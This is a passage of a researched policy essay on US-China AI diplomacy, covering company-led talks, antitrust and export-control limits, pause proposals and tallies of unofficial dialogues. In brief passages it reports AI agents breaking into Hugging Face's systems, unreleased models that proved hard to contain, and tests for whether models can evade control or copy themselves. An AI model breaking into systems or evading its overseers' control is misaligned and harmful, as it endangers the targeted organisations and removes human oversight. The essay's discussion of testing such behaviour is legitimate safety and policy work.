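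Companies can also change what they do without waiting for a treaty. In September 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council that his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Company leaders can also give diplomats information that would be hard to get from anyone else. At the same session, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that when OpenAI's agents broke into his company that summer, his staff tried to defend it with closed American models. The models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead.

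Company staff can't speak freely to foreign counterparts. Competition law, export controls and the need to protect trade secrets limit what they can say. They also risk revealing what their models can do, and officials in both countries suspect their motives.

### The Geneva meetings of 2023

Staff of three Western AI companies met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The meetings were secret until the Financial Times reported them in January 2024. *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, Il Sole 24 Ore's Italian summary of that report, lists scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions, according to Firstpost (2024).

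The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mostly on conflicts in the Middle East, convened the talks. Despite the Italian headline, the talks were not between American and Chinese companies. Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* notes that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part. According to DailyAI, Google DeepMind was briefed but did not attend either.

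The participants discussed how to develop more advanced AI safely and the danger that people would use AI to spread misinformation and divide societies. American, British and Chinese officials knew about the meetings, according to the newsletter Ben's Bites. The talks were still unofficial, but the officials' knowledge of them probably reassured the companies' lawyers and the Chinese institutions.

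The Financial Times reported that policy proposals from the talks contributed to discussions around the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, and the Bletchley summit that November. The convener also planned further meetings on technical proposals. The Geneva talks led to no known change in how a company tests or releases its models. The American staff could have made such a change at their own companies, but the Chinese scholars could not promise that Baidu would do the same.

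A more recent meeting also brought American developers together with Chinese experts rather than Chinese developers. In October 2026, a delegation from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI briefed technical staff and other employees at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026). *Chinese AI Safety Delegation Briefs OpenAI Staff in San Francisco* (Focal News, 2026) reports that they discussed China's approach to AI safety and whether countries could slow advanced AI together. The Trump administration was then considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

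Engineers from American and Chinese companies work together on narrower matters, such as the Singapore Consensus. In September 2024, Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu joined Microsoft, Google and Meta in developing security standards for language models through a Geneva-based body, according to GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards*. It is unclear whether the two countries' leading developers have ever held their own confidential dialogue about the dangers of frontier AI.

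Chinese companies have become warier of American visitors. In July 2026, several declined to meet a delegation of advisers to the US Congress, and observers saw this as a sign of a new Chinese approach to technology diplomacy (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*). The advisers arrived just as the United States was accusing the Chinese company Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models. By September, the US administration was threatening sanctions over distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one) (NPR, 2026, *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*). A Chinese engineer who discusses training methods with Americans might now worry that the conversation will be used as evidence for sanctions.

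### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever the justification, and agreements to limit output are the classic example. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that a court could treat a coordinated pause in AI development the same way, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

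Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme that shows the difficulty. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the developer has dealt with the danger and the model meets agreed safety thresholds.

According to Felstead, the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies bind themselves. If each decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement to prosecute, but none of them can count on the others to stop. A formal pact carries the highest risk. The companies could instead sign separate contracts with one auditor, which would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still halt another's work. Notification, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause effective, but they would also help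 a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

Safety may not be a defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead acknowledges that judges might see catastrophic risks from AI differently, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

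Four consumers brought such a case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, on 18 September 2026. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege harm to paying subscribers.

The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, not leaked documents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that its cooperation with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown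 pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

If the talks included Chinese developers, China's Anti-Monopoly Law would also apply. Article 17 forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology or products, although Article 20 exempts some agreements made in the public interest. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union includes agreements that limit "technical development" among those it prohibits.

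Companies have much more freedom when they lobby a government together. In 1961, in a case about railroads and truckers, the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors from campaigning together for a law, even one that would restrain trade. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore ask the US government to negotiate a slower pace of AI development with China, but they take a serious risk if they negotiate one themselves.

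### Export controls and trade secrets

The Export Administration Regulations, which the US Commerce Department enforces, cover conversations as well as shipments. Section 734.15 treats an oral or written exchange of technology with a foreign person as a "release", whether in the United States or abroad. An engineer could therefore export controlled know-how by answering a question over dinner in Geneva. Sharing know-how for making advanced chips with China requires a license, but much knowledge about AI software can be shared without one unless the recipient is on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist. The department added Zhipu AI to the list in January 2025.

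Section 734.7 excludes published information from these controls, including what a speaker presents at a conference open to the interested public. A closed dialogue doesn't meet that test, so participants who meet in private to speak more candidly lose this legal protection. China has its own restrictions, and since 2020 its catalogue of controlled technologies has included some kinds of AI, such as personalised recommendation.

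Separate American laws protect trade secrets, mainly the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Information counts as a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. An employee who passes it on without permission risks a civil suit. If prosecutors can prove criminal intent, the employee also risks up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if the theft was meant to benefit a foreign government. The company can share its own secrets, but it may lose legal protection for them if it does so without a confidentiality agreement. The Chatham House rule does not replace such an agreement, because it expressly allows listeners to use what they hear.

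The table applies these laws to subjects that might come up if staff of American and Chinese developers met in private.

| Subject | Main legal difficulty for the Americans |
|---|---|
| A safety test that the company has already published | Little or none |
| How an unreleased model failed a test | Trade secrets, and export rules if the details include controlled technology |
| How to build a more efficient AI chip | Export license |
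| When each company plans to release its next model | Competition law and trade secrets |
| A promise to pause if the others pause | Competition law, with a risk that a court finds it illegal per se |

Officials watch such contacts, even among American companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were reported in April 2026 to be working together against Chinese attempts to copy their models. The Justice Department's antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, would not discuss that case but said his staff monitored information-sharing in AI, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*.

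### Parallel pledges and seats at official meetings

Companies can avoid some of these problems by making promises to the public instead of to each other. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to decide what level of risk from its models would be intolerable, to explain how it would stay below that level, and to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

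Each company set its own limits, and none made its promise conditional on a rival's behaviour. That keeps the antitrust risk low, but a company that breaks its promise faces no penalty beyond embarrassment. In 2025, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed 12 companies with published frameworks, and Zhipu was not among them. Seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed safety commitments through a Chinese industry association in December 2024.

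Governments have also invited executives to their own meetings. In June 2026, at the Évian summit, France became the first host of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, to invite the heads of AI companies. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and France's Mistral AI joined the leaders for a working lunch on regulation, networks and computing infrastructure. Tanner and colleagues report that the summit's wider AI discussions included sharing information about incidents. The executives could tell the leaders directly what a rule would require of their engineers, but China is not a member of the G7.

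The following month the UN's telecommunications agency opened a commission of about 44 members, including Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the leaders of countries such as Rwanda, Estonia and Singapore. Its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, so it is unlikely to spend much time on the risks that concern Washington and Beijing.

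Company leaders had a better chance to address both governments at the Security Council, since the United States and China are permanent members. On 23 September, Roytburg reports, Amodei proposed that countries start with small agreements they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's promises, and after that a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. These ideas resemble the US-China incident channel, but Bessent had proposed that channel before either man spoke.

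### Calls for a slower pace

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's researchers argued that well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. The company expected to slow down or pause if the others verifiably did so.

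Company employees made a more modest request on 28 July, in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. They wrote that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*), but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Tools that worked only on American companies would not remove the pressure from Chinese competitors.

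Two months later Amodei went further. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that companies needed time to make their models safe. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law stood in the way.
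- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and evaluators had begun work there by November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined American legislation based on risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Amodei welcomed the incident channel and again urged Washington to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He still opposed stopping AI development, which he called infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

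Both governments had rejected a slowdown in September, when Trump wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president. Many in China suspected that the companies wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

Anthropic's positions encourage that suspicion. Testifying for the company before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips the most significant controllable factor that could let China's Communist Party catch up. Anthropic also refuses to serve any company majority-owned by Chinese organisations, wherever that company is based. In a paper on the year 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that China publicly rebuked the company a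 few weeks before the official talks in New York.

In his September essay, Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the US lead. American politicians may need to hear that before they agree to slow down, but it gives Beijing a reason to refuse. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He proposes that the United States threaten to throttle trade to bring about a mutual agreement. Amodei wants to keep the chip controls whatever China agrees to on safety, which would leave American negotiators unable to offer the concession Beijing wants most.

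### Whose interests do the companies serve?

Critics at home suspect instead that the companies want protection from competitors. In the autumn, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the bid "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse". Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for stricter regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

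The charge is plausible because extensive testing and verification cost money, and the largest companies can afford them most easily. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell closed models, and strict rules could burden the open models that compete with them, many of which are Chinese. Delangue told the Security Council that he feared a few companies and countries controlling AI more than he feared powerful AI itself. His company distributes open models, so he has a commercial interest too. An opinion article in The Daily Wire accuses Anthropic of using real geopolitical dangers to justify rules that would protect its dominance.

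Amodei replies that Anthropic has supported regulation for years despite such accusations, and that it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. This is the company's own account of its motives. The evaluators provide better evidence, because they can report failures that Anthropic would rather keep quiet. The employees' letter also weakens the idea that chief executives invented the danger to win favourable rules, although many of the signatories probably own shares in their employers.

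A company can believe in a danger and still prefer the remedy that hurts its rivals most, so the terms of any exemption matter more than the motives behind it. Felstead opposes a general exemption but favours a narrow one, with conditions to stop companies from using safety as cover for ordinary collusion. He thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop when a model crosses a set threshold, since companies would not be conspiring by obeying a law. Congress, rather than the largest companies, would set the threshold, and American diplomats could ask China to adopt a matching one.

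## How common official and unofficial talks are

Between January 2023 and early December 2026, Americans and Chinese held at least 14 unofficial meetings that were mainly about AI. Their governments held one official meeting mainly about AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and discussed AI again during the trade talks in New York in September 2026. Their presidents met six times. Unofficial talks are more common, but how much more common depends on what one counts, and nobody publishes a complete record.

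### Concordia AI's inventory

*The State of China-Western Track 1.5 and 2 Dialogues on AI*, an inventory by Concordia AI, is the closest thing to a census. It covers unofficial dialogues between China and Western countries, whether or not serving officials took part. The main results appear in Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China*, published on 14 May 2024, the day the US and Chinese governments met in Geneva. Concordia found eight dialogues since 2022 that focused on AI, only two of which focused on the safety and governance of frontier AI.

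Concordia seems to have counted series rather than meetings, since it treats IDAIS, which had met twice by then, as one dialogue. It also said there were at least 40 unofficial US-China dialogues on all subjects. Even if all eight AI dialogues had been between Americans and Chinese, AI would have been the main subject of at most a fifth of those US-China dialogues.

Like Xu and Sun, Concordia found that most participants were foreign policy and military experts, so several of the other six dialogues were probably about military AI. There were fewer scientists, company representatives and specialists in fields such as biosecurity. In *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, Siddiqui, Loke, Clare and colleagues (2025) recommended that international industry groups include Chinese companies in their existing dialogues or set up separate ones with them.

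The inventory is now more than two and a half years old and does not seem to have a successor. Concordia AI released a new edition of its general report on Chinese AI safety in July 2026, but the posts listed in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, from May to October include no announcement of an updated inventory.

### The count year by year

The table below counts an unofficial meeting if Americans and Chinese both took part, AI was the main subject, and the approximate date is public.

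| Year | Official meetings on AI | Leaders' meetings where AI came up | Unofficial meetings on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 1 | 3 (company staff in Geneva twice, IDAIS) |
| 2024 | 1 | 1 | 6 (Brookings-Tsinghua three times, IDAIS twice, Thailand) |
| 2025 | 0 | 1, by Chinese accounts | 3 (Brookings-Tsinghua twice, IDAIS) |
| 2026, to 5 December | 1, within trade talks | 3 | 2 (Brookings-Tsinghua, IDAIS) |
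| Total | 2 | 6 | 14 |

The figure for 2023 is almost certainly too low because it includes no rounds of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, which had averaged about two a year since 2019 but publicised little. The dialogue's eleventh round took place some time between June 2024 and February 2025, and the table assigns it to 2024.

The 2025 meeting between Xi and Trump in Busan, South Korea, is a doubtful case. According to Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China, Xi told Trump that the two countries had good prospects for cooperation in AI, but the American side did not acknowledge discussing it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, however, writes in the collection by Xiao and colleagues that both sides said afterwards they would keep advancing cooperation on AI. A remark by one leader is weak evidence of a discussion, and without Busan the total would be five.

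The official New York talks are doubtful for another reason, which is that CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) describes them as a meeting on both trade and AI. They count as an official discussion of AI, but not a meeting dedicated to it.

Unofficial groups met eight times between June 2024 and April 2026, while the governments held no AI talks. The pattern reversed in 2026, and the public record now has more official discussions of AI, including the summits, than unofficial ones. The conveners of unofficial talks may have become less active since their governments took over the subject, but it is at least as likely that some of this year's unofficial meetings have not yet become public.

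### How the ratio changes

| What is counted, 2023 to December 2026 | Unofficial | Official | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings mainly on AI with Americans and Chinese present | 14 | 1 | 14 to 1 |
| Only meetings in mainly US-China series | 7 | 1 | 7 to 1 |
| Only Track 2 meetings, with Track 1.5 left out | 7 | 1 | 7 to 1 |
| Meetings mainly on AI between China and any Western country | 19 | 2 | 9.5 to 1 |
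| US-China meetings with AI as the main subject or one of several | 16 | 2 | 8 to 1 |
| US-China meetings of any of these kinds, plus summits | 16 | 8 | 2 to 1 |
| US-China series instead of meetings | 5 | 2 | 2.5 to 1 |

Seven of the meetings were strictly bilateral: six rounds of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue and the one in Thailand. This count excludes IDAIS, which British and Canadian scientists also attend, and the Geneva meetings of company staff, which included the Canadian company Cohere.

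Leaving out Track 1.5 also gives a total of seven, though not the same seven. It excludes the IDAIS meeting in Venice, which policymakers joined, and all the Brookings-Tsinghua rounds, because their conveners invited official observers. This is the strictest way to count, since observers may not have attended every round.

Two more US-China dialogues qualify if AI need only be one of several subjects. One is a Track 1.5 dialogue that began in 2023. Chinese agencies and think tanks met an American group that included the Asia Society, a New York non-profit, for its third session in August 2026. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) lists political trust and trade on the agenda alongside AI. The other is a Track 2 dialogue on the digital economy, whose eighth session took place in Beijing in October 2025. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China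 Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) reports that former officials and experts discussed semiconductors, among other subjects. This dialogue would certainly belong in a count of talks relevant to chip controls, though perhaps not in one of talks about runaway AI agents.

The gap between unofficial and official talks is much smaller if each series is counted once, however many times it has met. The five unofficial series are Brookings-Tsinghua, IDAIS, the Geneva company talks, the group that met in Thailand, and a set of dialogues convened by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The official series are the dialogues that Biden and Trump each agreed to with Xi.

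None of these ratios measures influence. They count every meeting equally, although the leaders' meeting in Washington produced the incident channel, which 14 meetings of scholars had no authority to create. Chinese experts with many opportunities to talk unofficially still wanted the official channel back. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the Track 1 dialogue, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. A series can also meet often because its members enjoy it or its donor keeps paying. A speaker in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) said of the Brookings dialogue that "no one wants to have a conversation for its own sake", but the number of rounds cannot show whether the dialogue has avoided becoming one.

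### Talks between other countries

China and Britain held their first official dialogue on AI in Beijing on 20 May 2025. It was led by the head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department and the head of the British Foreign Office's science and technology department. The Chinese readout mentioned the "healthy, safe, and orderly development" of AI and help for developing countries, but gave little detail. Britain had published no readout when Concordia's AI Safety in China covered the meeting. Concordia thought that talks with Britain might keep China and the major Western countries in contact while the dialogue between China and the US was stalled. With this meeting and the five unofficial rounds between Chinese and European experts, the totals for China and the West are two official meetings and 19 unofficial ones.

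China and France issued a joint statement on AI during Xi's visit to Paris in May 2024, promising to deepen their discussions on how to govern it. A month earlier, China had announced plans for an AI policy dialogue with African countries. The plans focused on research, infrastructure and technology transfer and mentioned safety only briefly, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*. China and Zambia also lead a "Group of Friends" at the United Nations on helping developing countries build up their AI. More than 70 countries and international organisations attended its second meeting, in May 2025. China is therefore much more active in official AI talks of all kinds than its record with Washington suggests, though most of these talks have little to do with dangerous models.

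Unofficial talks without China are also common. The Forum for Cooperation on AI, which mainly involves the United States and its partners, held its 26th session in May 2025, according to Brookings, one of its hosts. Participants discussed how companies should report to the G7 on their AI governance. The forum was still meeting under the Chatham House rule in July 2026, when Tanner and colleagues wrote a briefing for it. Since its launch in 2020, it has met more times than all the US-China groups in the first table did between 2023 and 2026. A worldwide count that included it would be a poor measure of contact between rivals.

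The label "Track II" is also an unreliable guide to which talks to count, because organizers of similar meetings don't always use it. The Geneva foundation Globethics has published insights from three roundtables in a series called "Track II: Diplomacy for Global AI Safety". In December 2024, Concordia AI and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation held a closed workshop on safety testing for more than 20 specialists from more than six countries. Concordia AI's summary calls it a workshop, although it was held under the Chatham House rule and covered a subject that Track 2 groups often discuss.

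### Why unofficial talks are more numerous

Either government can prevent an official meeting, and each has been reluctant to hold one at different times. A former Biden official recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first gave the American proposal "a cold shoulder". The Chinese were unhappy about export controls and felt that competition over AI was intensifying. They changed their minds after seeing that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that China had little to lose by talking. The Trump administration then took office and, by the same account, dismissed AI safety entirely.

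Governments can also face criticism at home for agreeing to talks. Guest and Williams note that American policymakers sometimes complain that the United States has to make concessions to China just to get a dialogue. Think tanks avoid this complaint because they have no tariffs or chip licences to concede.

Officials need at least a rough position before they meet, and their ministries may not have one on a new technology. Brookings says its own dialogue explored emerging issues before the governments had fully worked out their views. Even when both governments have positions, those positions may be too far apart for a useful meeting. An article on the opinion site China-US Focus argues that the two countries assess the risks of AI differently, want different things from the talks, and tend to get stuck on sanctions and technology restrictions in official discussions. It recommends more use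 of Track 2. Another China-US Focus writer expects the most productive talks on military AI to remain unofficial, because a formal treaty is unlikely soon and parallel promises by the two governments would be hard to verify.

Governments also find it hard to staff a series of meetings. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this to fragmented bureaucracies on both sides and the turnover of senior American officials every four years. It argues that without agencies that can test models, define thresholds and authorise the next step, the leaders' endorsement creates "a channel rather than a process". The long gap after Geneva fits this explanation, but the new administration may simply not have cared about the subject. Unofficial teams can keep the same members through a change of president.

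Funding also helps explain why unofficial talks are more common. The private donors behind the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue did not need approval from Congress or a ministry, and several donors can pay for several series at once. Two governments need only one dialogue with each other on AI. They would probably hold fewer meetings than the scholars even if they got on well, so a ratio of 14 to 1 exaggerates how much they have neglected the subject.

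### Meetings missing from the count

Conveners keep many meetings secret, at least for a time. A count made at the end of 2023 would have missed both Geneva meetings of company staff, because the press did not report them until January 2024. Brookings says it and its Chinese partner worked discreetly, partly so that the two governments could gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. This is a good reason for secrecy, but it means that outsiders mainly count the groups that wanted publicity. IDAIS, which publishes a statement after each meeting, accounts for five of the 14 meetings.

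Other talks are mentioned only in passing. Scott Singer convenes Track 2 dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts for Carnegie, according to his biography in Singer and Munga (2026). The biography gives no dates, so these dialogues are included in the count of series but not the count of meetings. Xiao Qian refers to "a number of Track II dialogues" that have continued quietly, on subjects from loss of control to biological risks, but does not name them all.

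The table's list of official contacts is also incomplete. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, discussed AI with China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, according to the official who spoke to ChinaTalk. Such conversations can matter as much as a formal session, but the table excludes them because AI was only one item in a much broader relationship.

### The same people at several meetings

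The contacts behind the fourteen meetings overlap. The 14-member committee that steered the 2026 Singapore Consensus, as listed by the Singapore AI Safety Institute, included the four founders of IDAIS and two other signatories of the first IDAIS statement, Dawn Song and Max Tegmark. Another member, Chris Meserole, had helped start the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. Brian Tse, who signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai, runs Concordia, which compiled the inventory.

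The security experts' talks and the scientists' talks share some participants. Fu Ying led the Chinese side in the first Brookings rounds and later signed two IDAIS statements. Her centre at Tsinghua also organises the talks with European experts. So when Americans and Europeans each met a Chinese team in Munich on consecutive days in February 2025, these were counted as two meetings with one Chinese institution.

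Returning participants keep a dialogue moving, but a sixth meeting of the same 30 people reaches far fewer new institutions than a first meeting of 30 others. The number of different participants would be a better measure of how widely the two countries are in contact, but it is hard to obtain. Although the digital economy dialogue publishes the names of both delegations, Tsinghua's list of its AI team is incomplete.

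## How secrecy about frontier AI limits the talks

Much of frontier AI is secret, so Americans and Chinese cannot talk freely about it, however often they meet. Companies guard their unreleased models and training methods, governments guard military uses, and both guard security flaws. People at a dialogue therefore often don't know the facts that would settle an argument, or aren't allowed to share them.

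In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). The experts on both sides of a dialogue have probably never seen these models, so they may spend a day discussing the risks of systems that the companies have already surpassed. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If so, a model could cause an international incident before anyone outside the company knew it existed.

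Companies hide their training methods from domestic and foreign competitors, and an employee who describes those methods without permission can break trade-secret law. Military uses are even harder to discuss. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) argues that states have strategic reasons to conceal the tasks, data and models behind their diplomatic, intelligence and security work, so the most consequential uses of AI are the least visible. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that defence contractors have formed partnerships with leading AI companies. An engineer may therefore have to keep quiet about a weakness in a commercial model because an army also uses it.

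### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods, and Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that they are restricting access to the research. Conflicting warnings had unsettled the markets that week, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the government and the companies coordinated their statements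 to calm people.

The statement gives defenders most of what they need. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics, so anyone can protect a system by switching to them. Both companies plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. But every rival laboratory can also learn from the statement that the flaws exist and that an AI model can find them, which is a good reason to start looking. The companies seem to expect this, since they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs".

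An American at an unofficial dialogue could add almost nothing to the public text. Chinese banks and ministries presumably depend on some of the same cryptography and would benefit from knowing which parts are weak. But spies in either country could exploit a flaw that the other had not yet fixed. Neither government has said whether Washington told Beijing more in private. The new incident channel may not apply, because the models did what their testers wanted and nothing went wrong.

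### How a meeting could leak secrets

Guest and Williams name two dangers: proliferation, in which a rival learns a method, and unintended capabilities disclosure, in which it learns only how strong or weak the other country's AI is.

Suppose an American engineer tells a Chinese colleague how her company gets better judgements from the people who rate its model's answers. Developers use these ratings to train models to do what people want, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The colleague's next model may be safer, but it will also follow instructions better, including harmful ones. The United States then faces a stronger military and economic competitor. Guest and Williams think other countries could suffer too, because a closer race might tempt developers to cut corners on safety, and because each additional developer of powerful AI might be careless.

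A meeting can disclose capabilities even if nobody explains a technique. A participant may deliberately reveal what a model can do, hoping to build trust, although the government would have forbidden it. Perhaps more often, people reveal this in passing. If an engineer mentions that her company has begun testing for help with biological weapons, the others may conclude that its newest model can provide such help. News that a company has suddenly tightened its security would suggest much the same. These guesses may be wrong, but the Chatham House Rule allows everyone present to use them after the meeting.

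Disclosure mainly harms the country whose abilities become known. Guest and Williams give three examples. A rival that learns of excellent AI cyberdefences can invest in better attacks or compete in some other way. A rival that learns that the AI systems in a power grid fail easily knows what to target. A rival may also act more boldly once it is more certain of what the other military can do. The developer also loses if a competitor learns what it has achieved internally. It is less clear that the rest of the world is worse off, since governments sometimes reveal their strength deliberately and some of those disclosures have had a calming effect.

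American participants probably know more secrets about models than their Chinese counterparts do, because many of the strongest Chinese models are open. But Chinese participants know other things that their government wants to hide.

### Safer and riskier questions

Guest and Williams recommend seven themes that experts can discuss with little danger of either leak. Each theme also has a riskier side, and the questions in this table show the difference.

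| Theme | Safer question | Riskier question |
|---|---|---|
| Rules inside companies | When should a developer bring in outside auditors? | What did the auditors find in your unreleased model? |
| National regulation | Does one AI regulator work better than several? | Which danger in your newest models most needs a law? |
| International rules | Should a new AI body resemble the nuclear inspectorate in Vienna? | What have you seen in secret experiments that such a body should control? |
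| Keeping AI from third countries | When should researchers hold back a paper? | How exactly do you protect your model's weights from theft? |
| How AI could cause a catastrophe | What follows from published research on deceptive models? | Has an unreleased model deceived you? |
| Technical safety methods | How can AI systems from different companies avoid disrupting a market together? | How did you improve the human feedback in your training? |
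| Testing models | How can a tester find out whether a model could copy itself to another computer? | Which instructions make a model best at designing a weapon? |

Participants can answer most of the safer questions from published work, which anyone can read without attending. Guest and Williams suggest that meeting still adds common knowledge: each side learns that the other knows and worries about a risk, and becomes less likely to assume that the other will be reckless. They concede that talks on several themes would be more productive if participants could cite unpublished findings, but they do not estimate how much leakage a given gain in safety would justify.

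Even talks on a safe topic can reveal sensitive information. If the Americans keep returning to cyberattacks when asked which risks governments should tackle first, the Chinese may infer that American models have become better at carrying them out. Whatever the agenda, a spy could also copy a participant's laptop at the hotel, a risk that Guest and Williams don't address.

Guest and Williams's advice on testing has held up less well than the rest of their advice. They were more willing to share tests of whether a model can evade human control than tests of its knowledge of weapons, because a rival would find it hard to turn evasion directly into a weapon. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 makes that distinction look weaker. An agent that can get out of a closed network has skills hackers want, so a good method for drawing out and measuring evasion may also help someone build a better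 attacker. Guest and Williams partly foresaw this problem, warning that tests of whether a model can spread on its own might help people design more capable agents.

### Technical work that rivals could share

Joint research requires more openness than conversation does. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four dangers of such research: it could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or give the partner an opportunity for sabotage. The paper assesses four research areas against these dangers and rates verification and shared protocols as less challenging than infrastructure and evaluations.

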